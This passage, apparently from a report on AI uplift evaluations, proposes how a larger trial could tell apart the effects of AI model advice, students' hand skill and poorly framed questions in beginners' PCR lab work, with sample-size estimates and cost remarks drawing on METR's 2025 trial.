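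Within each group, half the students would do the work themselves, and the other half would direct a trained technician, who would follow their instructions exactly and correct nothing. The technician should not know where the advice came from. If a student's instructions produce a band on the gel when the technician follows them but not when the student does, the student's technique was at fault. If they fail both times, the plan was at fault, or the way the student explained it.

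If wrong advice is the main limit, people with the tested plan should do much better than people with the older model, even when they do the lab work themselves, and people with the current model should fall somewhere in between. If hand skill is the main limit, the technician should make a large difference and the source of advice a small one. Good advice and hand skill may also each help little without the other, in which case success would rise sharply only among people who had both.

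The researchers could test the effect of poor questions by having an experienced scientist ask the same model about problems that beginners had failed to solve with it. The scientist should have only the facts that the beginner could have reported, such as which tubes had failed and what the control showed. If the scientist got the right answer, the model could supply it and the beginner's question was the obstacle.

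Participants should also submit a written plan before each attempt, along with an explanation of any earlier failure. Experts who did not know which group a person was in could then mark both. Researchers would not have to rely on the last attempt alone, and could see whether someone had abandoned a good plan after a handling mistake. They would also spend less time searching hundreds of pages of conversation for bad advice, which METR names as a practical problem with these trials.

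Such a trial would need to be larger than the one in 2025. If about half of the beginners succeed without special help, a trial needs about 170 people in each group being compared to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. About 340 people would be enough to test both one change in advice and the use of a technician, because each person can count in both comparisons. Testing whether the effect of one depends on the other would take roughly four times as many people for an effect of the same size, and each further source of advice would require more.

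Testing more models would not raise the cost in proportion. METR says most of the expense of the 2025 trial was fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. A PCR takes hours instead of weeks, so a beginner could make many attempts in a few days and the researchers could see whether her troubleshooting improved between attempts.
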